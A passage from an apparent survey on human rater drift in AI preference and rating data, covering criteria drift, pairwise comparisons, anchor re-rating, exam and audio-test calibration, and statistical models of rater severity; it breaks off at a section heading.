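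Large labs collect judgments in batches to train a reward model, so they can't easily avoid storing labels. Even Deep COACH saves labels and reuses them to learn more from each one. It stores every action with the probability the learner gave it at the time, and multiplies the later update by the ratio of the current probability to the old one. This corrects for changes in how often the learner takes the action, but not for changes in the rater's standard. An old +5 for the middle action still pushes the learner toward that action after it has mastered the best one.

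Late in training, Deep COACH sometimes cut through the middle of the room during the patrol task. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to a small set of updates from stored experience, and say the learner nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Outdated praise may also have contributed, but the researchers did not test for it.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, regard shifting expectations as a defect in the data. They want a learner to keep improving after the person has left, so they have to train a reward model on stored scores. Fifty people continuously scored a learner in three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behavior, especially in the two more complex games. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding a learner for exploring at first and later penalizing it for not heading toward the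 goal.

The explanation is plausible, but Ji and Chen's plots show which scores people gave, not when they gave them, and lapses of attention could produce the same scatter. To limit the problem, they compare scores only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. When the feedback was good, reward models built from these comparisons trained better learners than models fitted to the raw scores did.

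MacGlashan and colleagues call a shifting standard a training strategy, while Ji and Chen call it inconsistency. They agree that people's standards move but differ over how long a label has to stay valid. A standard that rises with the learner works as a ratchet if each label takes effect before the standard changes. If a reward model later combines those labels without a record of which standard applied to each, they are a corrupted signal.

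### Criteria drift

In the dog experiment, participants knew from the start which route they wanted. People who judge written answers often don't know what they want until they have read some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria.

Researchers observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks and selects those that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most worked on the task the researchers supplied, in which a language model picked out up to three well-known names from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that included something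 other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

The practitioners were grading one set of outputs, so these changes weren't a response to a better model, but they are still a reason to let standards move. If people learn what they want by grading, their first criteria are the least informed, and requiring them to keep those criteria preserves early mistakes. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A lab that insists on consistency may get more grades like these.

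Later work has built on the finding. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a language model's scores for material such as essays and résumés. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually, as they looked at scored examples. Chopra and colleagues then built Attune, a system that derives criteria from comparisons between the records, so users don't have to write them in advance. *RubricCraft* (2026), which looks for flaws in the criteria given to an AI judge, describes criteria drift as its closest precedent.

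But new criteria aren't necessarily better. They may simply reflect the outputs that people happened to see. Standards can also loosen, as they did when the two practitioners relaxed the proper-noun rule. The practitioners may have realized that the rule was too strict, or they may have gotten used to the model's mistakes.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five math teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers to three prompts. They then read three answers to each prompt and revised their criteria or added new ones.

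Some of the added criteria drew on expertise. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria copied features of the answers, as when participants who had just seen encouraging answers with clear formatting began to ask for encouragement and formatting. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Their new and revised criteria included an average of 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

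The language models also turned features of the answers into criteria, which is hard to describe as a model finding out what it wants. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new cases. They ask how much of the human drift is the same thing, but they can't tell from their study because they did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable scores.

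In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who judged chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria with practice, but not necessarily more accurate. In one case from the second round, they gave mostly positive scores because they valued length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy. A model trained on those labels would learn to write longer answers.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output, and return later to look for errors and omissions. With the original and revised criteria, a developer could at least see what had changed and ask the experts to justify it, but the old labels would still reflect the old criteria. Several of the practitioners who used EvalGen changed their earlier grades, which is easy after a few dozen outputs. A lab that revises its criteria after months of collection has to pay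 for new judgments of the old outputs, discard the old labels, or train on labels that reflect two sets of criteria.

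## The case for asking only which of two outputs is better

Labs that store raters' judgments need them to stay valid after the raters' standards have shifted. One proposal is to ask raters only which of two outputs is better, instead of how good each one is. A rater who can see both outputs doesn't have to remember how good an output ought to be.

The argument dates back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927), which describes a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge's impression of the same specimen varies slightly from one look to the next. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens being compared. The choice depends on the difference between the two impressions, so the effect of the mood largely cancels out.

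British exam researchers adopted comparisons for a similar reason when studying whether different exam boards required the same quality of work for the same grade. *Monitoring and investigating comparability* describes an older method, in which examiners kept in mind the standard of a typical candidate at a grade boundary and judged whether each exam script was above, at or below it. In later studies, judges chose the better of two scripts. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that this removes differences in judges' severity, because it no longer matters how good a judge thinks the scripts are in absolute terms.

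### Why a shared standard cancels

Suppose a rater sees each output's quality relative to their current standard, so that A seems worth s_A − r_t and B seems worth s_B − r_t. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(s_A − r_t) − (s_B − r_t)]))

= 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

When a rater only chooses the better of two outputs, the rater's standard cancels out because it applies equally to both. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* adds the condition that each judge is consistently harsh or lenient. For a single comparison, that consistency only has to last while the rater judges the two outputs. Standards can differ between raters and change from month to month, so a developer can pool comparisons from January and June even if the June raters expect much more.

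### What doesn't cancel

Raters may come to care about different qualities. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes a rater's view of an item as a weighted sum of its features. Suppose A is 2 points more fluent than B, and B is 2 points more accurate than A. A rater who gives fluency a weight of 0.6 and accuracy a weight of 0.4 scores A 0.4 points higher and so picks A 60% of the time. If the weights swap, the rater picks A only 40% of the time.

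Closer reading leaves comparisons unchanged only if it lowers raters' opinions of both outputs equally. Suppose A seems 1 point better than B and wins 73% of the time. Then raters start checking citations and find that A invented one. If that makes A seem 2 points worse, it wins only 27% of the time. The later judgments are better, but a reward model trained on equal numbers of earlier and later judgments would rate A and B as equally good.

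Raters may also become more or less willing to call a tie, which developers often count as half a win for each side. If 40% of A's wins and 40% of its losses become ties, A's share falls from 73% to about 64%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats for expert judgments of aesthetics and found that individual raters called ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Forcing raters to choose avoids the problem of ties, although choices between nearly equal outputs may be unreliable.

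Finally, seeing one output can affect how a rater judges the other. Thurstone noted that an unusually good specimen may make the one beside it look worse, but he expected the effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting. This contrast exaggerates the gap between the outputs without changing which one is better.

### Why preference-based training adopted comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose method drew on TAMER, made comparisons the usual format for training on human preferences. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games or simulated robots. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. Most answers took three to five seconds. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, although ordinary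 reinforcement learning had access to the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give them much more consistently than scores. However, their controlled test of the two formats used simulated feedback. They trained one reward model on the true scores of clips and another on comparisons derived from those scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Because a simulated rater's standards don't shift, the test can't show how drift affects either format.

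In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his blog that is also on Arbital, Paul Christiano imagined having to rate an AI system's actions. He found that the ratings would depend on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. Both change as a system improves, so the standard behind the ratings could drift. Ratings would also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and yet extremely consistent, and it is hard to achieve both.

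Chatbot Arena asks voters which of two outputs is better because Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) considered it too difficult to get a large, varied public to follow one grading scheme.

Comparisons are still central to reward modeling. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model "a necessary foundation" and looks for better ways to choose which pairs people judge. Developers also use other formats. *SoliReward* (2025) describes reward models for video that learn from comparisons, scores, or yes-or-no checklists. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) keeps human comparisons out of the reward and uses them only to check the results on 150 pairs of responses.

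### Ratings and comparisons side by side

Comparisons should produce better agreement than scores if raters differ mainly in severity. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, a difference that comparisons would remove. Agreement was modestly higher with comparisons. Individual rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when raters made comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

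Narimanzadeh and colleagues studied the effect of severity by simulating 100 raters, each with a personal threshold for saying yes, and 512 items, such as comments that might be toxic. One method labeled each item by the majority of three yes-or-no votes. The other had raters compare random pairs, turned the results into Elo scores, and labeled every item with an above-average score as a yes. The advantage of comparisons grew as the raters' thresholds differed more.

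The simulation favored comparisons in one way, by making the average item the correct cutoff. Comparisons can find the average of a set, but finding any other cutoff would require more information. The simulated raters' thresholds also differed from each other but did not change over time. People took part only in a separate pilot, where they compared Twitter conversations but did not label them one by one, so the study did not test the two formats against each other with people.

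For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia had three to five raters score both responses in each pair for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and by how much. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

Agreement between raters on the comparisons was initially only 0.489, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. That is higher than the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, but removing hard cases did much to raise it.

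Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each format, and the two kinds did almost equally well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7. Without information on how strongly raters preferred the winner, comparisons gave only 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1. So when standards are reasonably stable, ratings can be as useful as comparisons, and using both can work better than using either alone. The raters saw both responses when they scored them, though, which may have made their ratings steadier than ratings of single outputs would be.

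*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) combined the formats. Professional translators saw up to four Japanese translations of an English source at once, marked the errors in each, and scored each from 0 to 100. The translations came from nine AI systems and a human translator. The last two columns of the table give the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

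| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between two raters | Difference between one rater's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing raters three translations at once cut rating time by 31% and made different raters agree more, but it didn't make individual raters more consistent with themselves. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point. The format had a larger effect, raising the average score of all ten sources when raters saw several translations at once. The weakest system rose from 58.0 alone to 64.5 in groups of three. A developer who switched formats between batches could mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the model.

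Scores given side by side also depend on the rater's standard. If raters become harsher, all the scores on the screen can fall together, leaving only the differences between them unaffected.

None of these studies followed raters while a model improved, so they test whether comparisons remove differences between people but not whether they remove drift over time. Chatbot Arena provides more direct evidence on drift, since its ranking stayed fairly stable while rejections rose.

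### The missing zero point

Subtracting one output's score from the other's removes the rater's standard, but it also removes any record of how good the outputs are. Only differences between scores matter, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. A reward model's training data lack even more information, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. The scores for each prompt can therefore be shifted by a different unknown constant, and the comparisons don't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another.

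A comparison model's scores are therefore hard to interpret on their own. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, which was trained on comparisons, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.65, and no point on that scale meant "good enough". Their model trained on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer could use it to discard every response that scored below 3. With the comparison model, the developer can keep the best of ten responses to a prompt, but all ten might be bad.

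Advocates of comparisons can reply that reinforcement learning needs only the differences between scores. Wang and colleagues had the main model write four responses to each prompt and judged each against the average score of the other three, which cancels the prompt's unknown constant. The trained model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, an automated test of chatbot answers, up from 55.7. But a developer can't use differences alone to decide whether a model is good enough to release, or whether it should decline to answer because all its candidate answers are unacceptable.

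One remedy is to let raters reject both outputs, as Chatbot Arena and Nvidia did, but those rejections depend on the raters' shifting standards. Wang and colleagues excluded the rejected pairs from the preference data, so the standards don't affect individual labels but still influence which pairs remain. A safer design would always ask which output is better and then ask separately whether that output is acceptable. Shifts in raters' standards could then distort the answers about acceptability without removing any comparisons.

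### Linking distant versions

Comparisons can measure progress only if some of them pair outputs from different versions of the model. If every pair in a batch comes from the current version, the comparisons show which of its outputs are better but not whether it is better than the previous version.

Comparing the first version directly with the latest may not help much, because nearly every vote could go the same way. A 98% win rate means a gap of 3.9 and a 99.5% win rate means a gap of 5.3, so a handful of votes can change the estimate considerably. Developers can instead compare each version with the one before and add up the gaps. Bramley gives the algebra, which works because the log of the odds is a difference between scores:

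log odds(A beats C) = (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C)

If each of five versions beats the previous one 60% of the time, each step is worth 0.41 in log-odds. After four steps, the fifth version leads the first by 1.62, which implies that it would win about 84% of direct comparisons.

Comparing every pair of items takes many comparisons; *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* gives the example of 20 items, which need 190. But the estimates don't require every pair. In the simulations and the Twitter pilot, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 500 items to 1,000 would then take about 2.2 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed to compare every pair. Using fewer comparisons doesn't resolve Bramley's practical objections that comparing long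 pieces of work is tedious and that judges remember items they have seen before, even though the statistics assume that each comparison is independent.

Errors also build up along a chain. If each of the four steps has an independent random error of 0.1, the total has an error of 0.2. A consistent error adds up faster, so raters who favor whatever is new by 0.1 at every step would inflate the total by 0.4.

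A change in what raters value is harder to correct. If the raters who compared versions 1 and 2 cared mostly about fluency, and those who compared versions 4 and 5 cared mostly about accuracy, the chain adds up gaps that measure different things. The total might not match which of versions 1 and 5 either group would choose. Asking the current raters to judge some of the earliest pairs again could reveal the problem, but collecting more comparisons of neighboring versions wouldn't.

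## The case for re-rating fixed items to hold the scale in place

A developer who needs to know how good a model's outputs are, not just which of two is better, has to keep collecting ratings and find out how far raters' standards have shifted. The most direct way to measure the shift is to have raters judge some old outputs again.

### How the correction works

1. The developer sets aside some anchor items, which are saved prompts with saved outputs of varying quality.
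2. Raters score the anchors as part of the first batch.
3. In each later batch, the developer hides the same anchors among the new outputs, in random order.
4. The developer works out how much the anchors' average score has changed since the first batch, and subtracts that change from the scores of the new outputs.

If a rating is q − r_t, an anchor's rating moves by −(r_t − r_1), because its quality stays the same. Subtracting this movement from a new output's rating gives

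(q − r_t) + (r_t − r_1) = q − r_1

Every output is then on the first batch's scale. The table applies this to the earlier example of five model versions, where the raters' standard rises by 80% of the model's improvement. The anchor has a quality of 5.

| Version | Average rating of new outputs | Anchor's rating | Anchor's movement | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
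| 2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −1.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | −3.2 | 9.0 |

The corrected averages match the real quality of each version. They also let us calculate k, because the standard rose by 3.2 points while the outputs improved by 4.

The same subtraction can work on votes. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes on a frozen model's pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues reduced that rise to 0.19 points by subtracting the change on other frozen pairs.

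### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if raters' standards shift equally for anchors and new outputs. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that reviewers scoring an AI agent differed in severity on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on questions of fact, such as whether the video froze. These are differences between people, but drift over time could be just as uneven. If so, a developer would need separate anchors for each kind of question, and probably for each kind of task.

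According to the paper, if both reviewers' standards drift together, the result looks exactly like a change in the agent. Re-rating an anchor item can reveal this drift, but checking one reviewer against the other can't.

Raters also have to judge the anchors from scratch each time. Someone who recognizes an anchor may repeat the old score. If a third of the raters did this, a real drift of 3.2 points would appear as 2.1, and the developer would correct too little. Long gaps between repeats and a large pool of anchors make recognition less likely.

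The pool of fixed items needs to be large because people often label the same item differently the second time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a labeling project on antithesis, one rater gave the same label to only 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other to 67.

The anchors must also cover the range of quality that raters are judging. In the earlier accept/reject example, the standard rises from 5 to 8.2. Raters reject an output of quality 4 throughout and accept one of quality 9 throughout, so re-rating either one would not reveal the rise. As the model improves, the developer has to add higher-quality anchors and have raters score old and new anchors together in at least one batch to link them. Human-written references have a similar problem once models surpass them.

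Even a correct adjustment only restores the standard raters used for the first batch, which may not be the best one. If raters have started to check citations, fixed items with invented citations might lose 2 points when they are re-rated. The developer would then add 2 points to every new output, including those with sound citations. Re-rating can reveal that raters' judgments have changed, but adding the same number to every score can't correct for a change in what raters look for.

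### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used an anchor to test whether an AI system's research ideas had improved. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from the system. The seventh was the anchor, a summary of someone else's published paper in the researcher's field. Each researcher rated the same anchor both times, without being told it would return.

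After the first round, the team adjusted the system's automatic evaluator to match human ratings. The evaluator then picked six ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100 candidates. On a scale from 0 to 10, the new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the control's score also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on the control, the new selection scored about 0.16 points lower than the old one.

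The control's rise was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The rise was toward leniency, so the study doesn't support the idea that experience makes raters harsher. The corrected change is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The new ideas may really have been better, but the ratings can't establish that.

The control and the AI ideas may also have drifted by different amounts. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. When Zhang and colleagues left these out, the uncorrected gain was 0.57 points. Since the overall gain was only 0.29, ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have stayed roughly level while the control's rose. The control might have behaved differently because it came from a published paper and scored much higher than the AI ideas. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice,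 scores rose by only 0.13, which was also not significant. Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave about half of the original gain.

The study also suggests roughly how many re-ratings a developer needs. One person's two scores for the same idea varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points could count as a real change of opinion. Averaging over 63 people narrowed the uncertainty to about 0.6 points either way. With ratings this noisy, a developer would need about 200 repeated ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.44 points, and about 500 to measure drift to within 0.2 points. Adjusting each rater's scores by that person's change on a single anchor would add a lot of noise to the individual labels, so a developer should use the average change across many anchors.

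Subtracting a single number makes sense only when raters' priorities are stable, and one result suggests they were. The researchers gave originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same weight in both rounds, and any changes were too small to be significant.

### Old essays and new examiners

Large exam programs have long had to keep scores comparable from year to year. To prevent drift, raters typically practice before a scoring session on calibration scripts, which are essays whose scores experts have already agreed on, and supervisors may mix more of these into the live work. To measure any drift that remains, programs use trend scoring, which *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes as taking a set of responses from the first scoring occasion and rescoring them on the second. These responses should be different from the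 calibration scripts, since raters would recognize essays they had practiced on.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, describe two common checks: the share of essays that get exactly the same score when re-rated, and a t-test on the difference between the average scores. The share of identical scores falls when raters drift, but also when they become careless. Comparing the averages can show whether the later raters are harsher or more lenient.

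Programs can choose essays to re-rate in proportion to how common each original score was, or take an equal number from each score level. Equal numbers give more information about rare scores, but they can make raters' standards seem to drift when they haven't. Some top-scoring essays were lucky the first time and will probably score lower when re-rated. If the correlation between first and second scores is about 0.6, as it was for the scientists' control ideas, an essay that first scored 3 points above average will next score about 1.8 above average, even if the standard hasn't changed. A developer who picked mostly highly rated anchors could mistake this drop for raters becoming stricter. One solution is to choose anchors using one set of ratings and measure drift from a second set. Donoghue and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical procedures make the wrong assumption about how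 the essays were sampled.

Drift in exam scoring can be very small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary of a 2019 journal article by the scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that essay raters in one program became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. This is encouraging for calibration, but the article did not compare calibrated raters with uncalibrated ones. Students' essays also don't improve from month to month as a model's outputs do, so examiners have less reason to raise their standards.

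### Listening tests with built-in anchors

Audio engineers include fixed items in every test they run with MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), their standard method for judging medium-quality sound. The International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the rules. Listeners hear an original recording and score several processed versions of it out of 100. They also score three fixed items: an unmarked copy of the original, a low anchor that keeps only frequencies below 3.5 kHz, and a middle anchor that keeps only those below 7 kHz.

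The hidden items also help researchers identify unreliable listeners. The rules exclude anyone who, on more than 15% of the test items, scores the hidden original below 90 or scores the middle anchor above 90. But the ITU warns that anchors can affect the results, and recommends anchors whose flaws resemble those of the systems under test.

Zieliński (2015) found in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* that listeners can use a scale differently even when they hear the same best and worst sounds. Inexperienced listeners scored 11 versions of a jazz-rock excerpt. All of them heard the same original and the same two anchors, but the other versions were mostly good for some listeners and mostly poor for others. The middle anchor scored up to 27.3 points lower among the good versions than among the poor ones. Earlier tests with experienced listeners had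 found maximum differences of 22 and 17 points.

Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts a difference of about this size. The best and worst sounds were the same in both sets, so the middle anchor had the same range value in both. But it was better than two of the ten other sounds in the good set and seven of the ten in the poor set, which gives frequency values of 0.2 and 0.7. If range and frequency are weighted equally, the theory predicts a difference of 25 points.

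Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, discuss a related habit called the "rubber ruler", in which listeners stretch their scores to fill the scale whatever the real range of quality. They note that tests with anchors aren't completely free of such effects.

Anchors can still show how the scale has moved, even though including them doesn't hold it in place. In Zieliński's experiment, the change was clear at the middle anchor but shrank toward the ends of the scale, so a developer with only very good and very bad anchors could have missed it. Adding 27 points to every score in the good set would correct the middle but push the best sounds above 100. The developer would need a correction that varies with quality, estimated from anchors at several levels.

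These results also affect where anchors should go. To correct new ratings, raters should see the anchors among the new outputs, so that the correction includes the new outputs' effect on the anchors' scores. To find out whether raters' standards have shifted over the long term, the developer should also have them score the anchors in a separate session, alongside the same other outputs each time. Otherwise a better batch could lower the anchors' scores even if the raters' long-term standards hadn't changed.

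### Ratings that nobody can repeat

Some rating systems have no fixed items to re-rate. On a large online labor market, for example, employers rate freelancers after each job, and every job is different. The share of perfect five-star ratings there rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To find a second measure of satisfaction that would drift less, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, trained a model to predict each early review's star rating from its text, then applied the model to later reviews.

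The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but under the early standard the later reviews would have averaged only 4.25. Filippas and colleagues attribute the other 67.7% of the rise to lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Employers may also have become kinder in their written reviews, in which case 67.7% is too low. An earlier version of the research, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at "at least 35-45%", so it is clearer that standards fell than by how much.

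Employers seem to have become lenient because freelancers can lose work over a bad rating. Of those who reported privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public. When the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, those started to rise too. Chatbot raters should feel less of this pressure because a chatbot doesn't depend on ratings for income.

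### Rewording the scale

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) tested whether new wording could undo the inflation in the same labor market. For 90 days, the platform added a question to its feedback form and randomly varied the answers clients could choose. Some clients rated freelancers from 0 to 5, while others chose from descriptions, such as a list that ran from "Terrible" through "Good" and "Phenomenal" to "Best possible freelancer!"

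The top score made up 80.6% of ratings on the numeric scale, while the top answer made up at most 35.8% on any of the worded scales. The worded answers were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to hire that person again, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a 5.

Average ratings on the new scales did not visibly rise over the 90 days, whereas ratings on the numeric scale the platform introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in three months. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings, Garg and Johari estimate that scores may rise by as much as a full point by the time a client has given 100. The averages stayed flat partly because most clients gave few ratings. A professional rater can judge 100 chatbot answers in a few days, so better wording might reset the scale but not hold it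 in place for long.

The wording of the labels matters too. "Best freelancer I've hired" ties the top score to the rater's own experience, and a label such as "best answer I've seen" would become harder to earn as a model improved. A description such as "answers every part of the question and contains no false claims" depends less on what the rater has seen before. But Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, concludes that listening-test assessments are "inherently relative" and that researchers shouldn't treat verbal labels as fixed points on a scale. In later MUSHRA tests with more than 120 listeners, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) found that the mix of sounds distorted the scale more than the labels did.

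### Calibration for chatbot raters

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to remedy drift in raters' labels. There is little published evidence on how well these methods or fixed guidelines like Meta's work in preference collection.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that one expert judging aesthetics gave the lowest or highest possible score to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. Calibration might bring such raters closer together, but the study did not test this.

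*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the field still lacks tools to tell which judgments reflect stable preferences. Hidden repeats would help, since a preference that changes from one week to the next is probably not stable. A lab could also use them to test whether calibration works, by recalibrating a random half of its raters before each batch and comparing how far the ratings of repeated items shift in each half. If the ratings were as noisy as the scientists' were, the lab would need about 400 repeated ratings from each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale.

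## The case for estimating rater drift statistically

Each batch contains only a few anchor items, and their scores are noisy. A developer can learn more from the same budget by fitting one statistical model to all the ratings. The model can then estimate how harsh each rater was at different times, using every output that two raters both scored and every rater who worked on more than one batch.

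### Splitting a score into parts

The simplest model treats a score as a sum:

y = q − b_j − r_t + e

Here q is the output's quality, b_j is the severity of rater j compared with other raters, r_t is the standard that all raters share at time t, and e is noise. The developer sees only the ratings, y, and looks for the values of the other terms that fit them best.

Exam scores come in categories, so exam researchers usually put the same sum into the odds of each score. This is the many-facet Rasch model. In one version, the log odds of a score of m rather than m − 1 are

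1.7 × (q − task difficulty − b_j − r_t − d_m)

where d_m is the extra difficulty of getting from m − 1 to m. If the shared standard rises by 0.5, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall to 43% of what they were.

A model with a single time effect assumes that all raters drift together. Other models estimate a separate severity for every rater on every day, which leaves little data for each estimate. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, adds the assumption that a rater's severity today equals yesterday's plus a random step. This lets severity change over time while using each day's ratings to help estimate the next day's severity. The model also estimates a typical step size for each rater, which is close to zero for steady raters.

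Uto tested this on simulated essay scores, where raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1. When every rater scored every essay, the typical error in the estimated severities was 0.17 with the new assumption and 0.24 without it. When only two raters scored each essay, the errors were 0.28 and 0.40. The simulated raters drifted in random steps, which matches the assumption, so the test only shows how much the assumption helps when it is true.

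Uto also reports good results on real essays by 134 students. Ten raters scored them over four days, and the data also included raters told to become harsher or more lenient from day to day. Each rater read the essays in random order, so the essays were about equally good each day. If a rater's scores fell on the fourth day, the rater's standards had probably changed. AI developers can't usually make this inference, because later batches come from a better model.

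### Why more ratings can't separate progress from drift

With two batches, the average ratings are Q_1 − r_1 and Q_2 − r_2. The change between them is

(Q_2 − Q_1) − (r_2 − r_1)

Adding the same amount to Q_2 and r_2 leaves this unchanged. In the earlier example of five model versions, the average rating first rose from 5.0 to 5.2. That rise fits the true improvement of 1 point with raters becoming 0.8 stricter, an improvement of 0.2 under a fixed standard, or a decline of 0.3 with raters becoming 0.5 more lenient. Collecting more ratings would not help the developer distinguish between these explanations.

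Allowing the standard to change over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer assumes that quality and the standard move in independent random steps of the same typical size. The best estimate then splits the 0.2 rise in ratings equally, into an improvement of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 in the standard, when in the example the model improved by 1 and the standard rose by 0.8. The estimate depends on the assumed step sizes, and more ratings wouldn't correct it.

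To separate the two, the batches need something in common. Anchor items provide this, and so does a frozen model. If the developer mixes new outputs from version 1 into the second batch, on the same kinds of prompts, their average rating is Q_1 − r_2. Then

- progress is (Q_2 − r_2) − (Q_1 − r_2) = Q_2 − Q_1
- drift is (Q_1 − r_1) − (Q_1 − r_2) = r_2 − r_1

Raters can't remember these outputs, because they are new. But their quality varies, so the developer needs more new outputs than repeated anchor items to get the same precision.

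If rater A scores the first batch and rater B the second, the change in the average also includes the difference in their severity, b_A − b_B. Outputs from the frozen model would show that the second batch was scored more harshly, but not whether B is a harsher rater or standards in general had risen. If A and B score some of the same outputs in one batch, the difference between their scores on those outputs gives the difference in severity. Not every pair of raters has to overlap, since A and C can be compared through B if each shares some outputs with B.

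This overlap lets the developer measure each rater's severity. The developer still needs fixed items or frozen models to measure the drift that raters share, r_t, because it cancels when one rater's score is subtracted from another's.

### How a new reviewer hid an AI agent's progress

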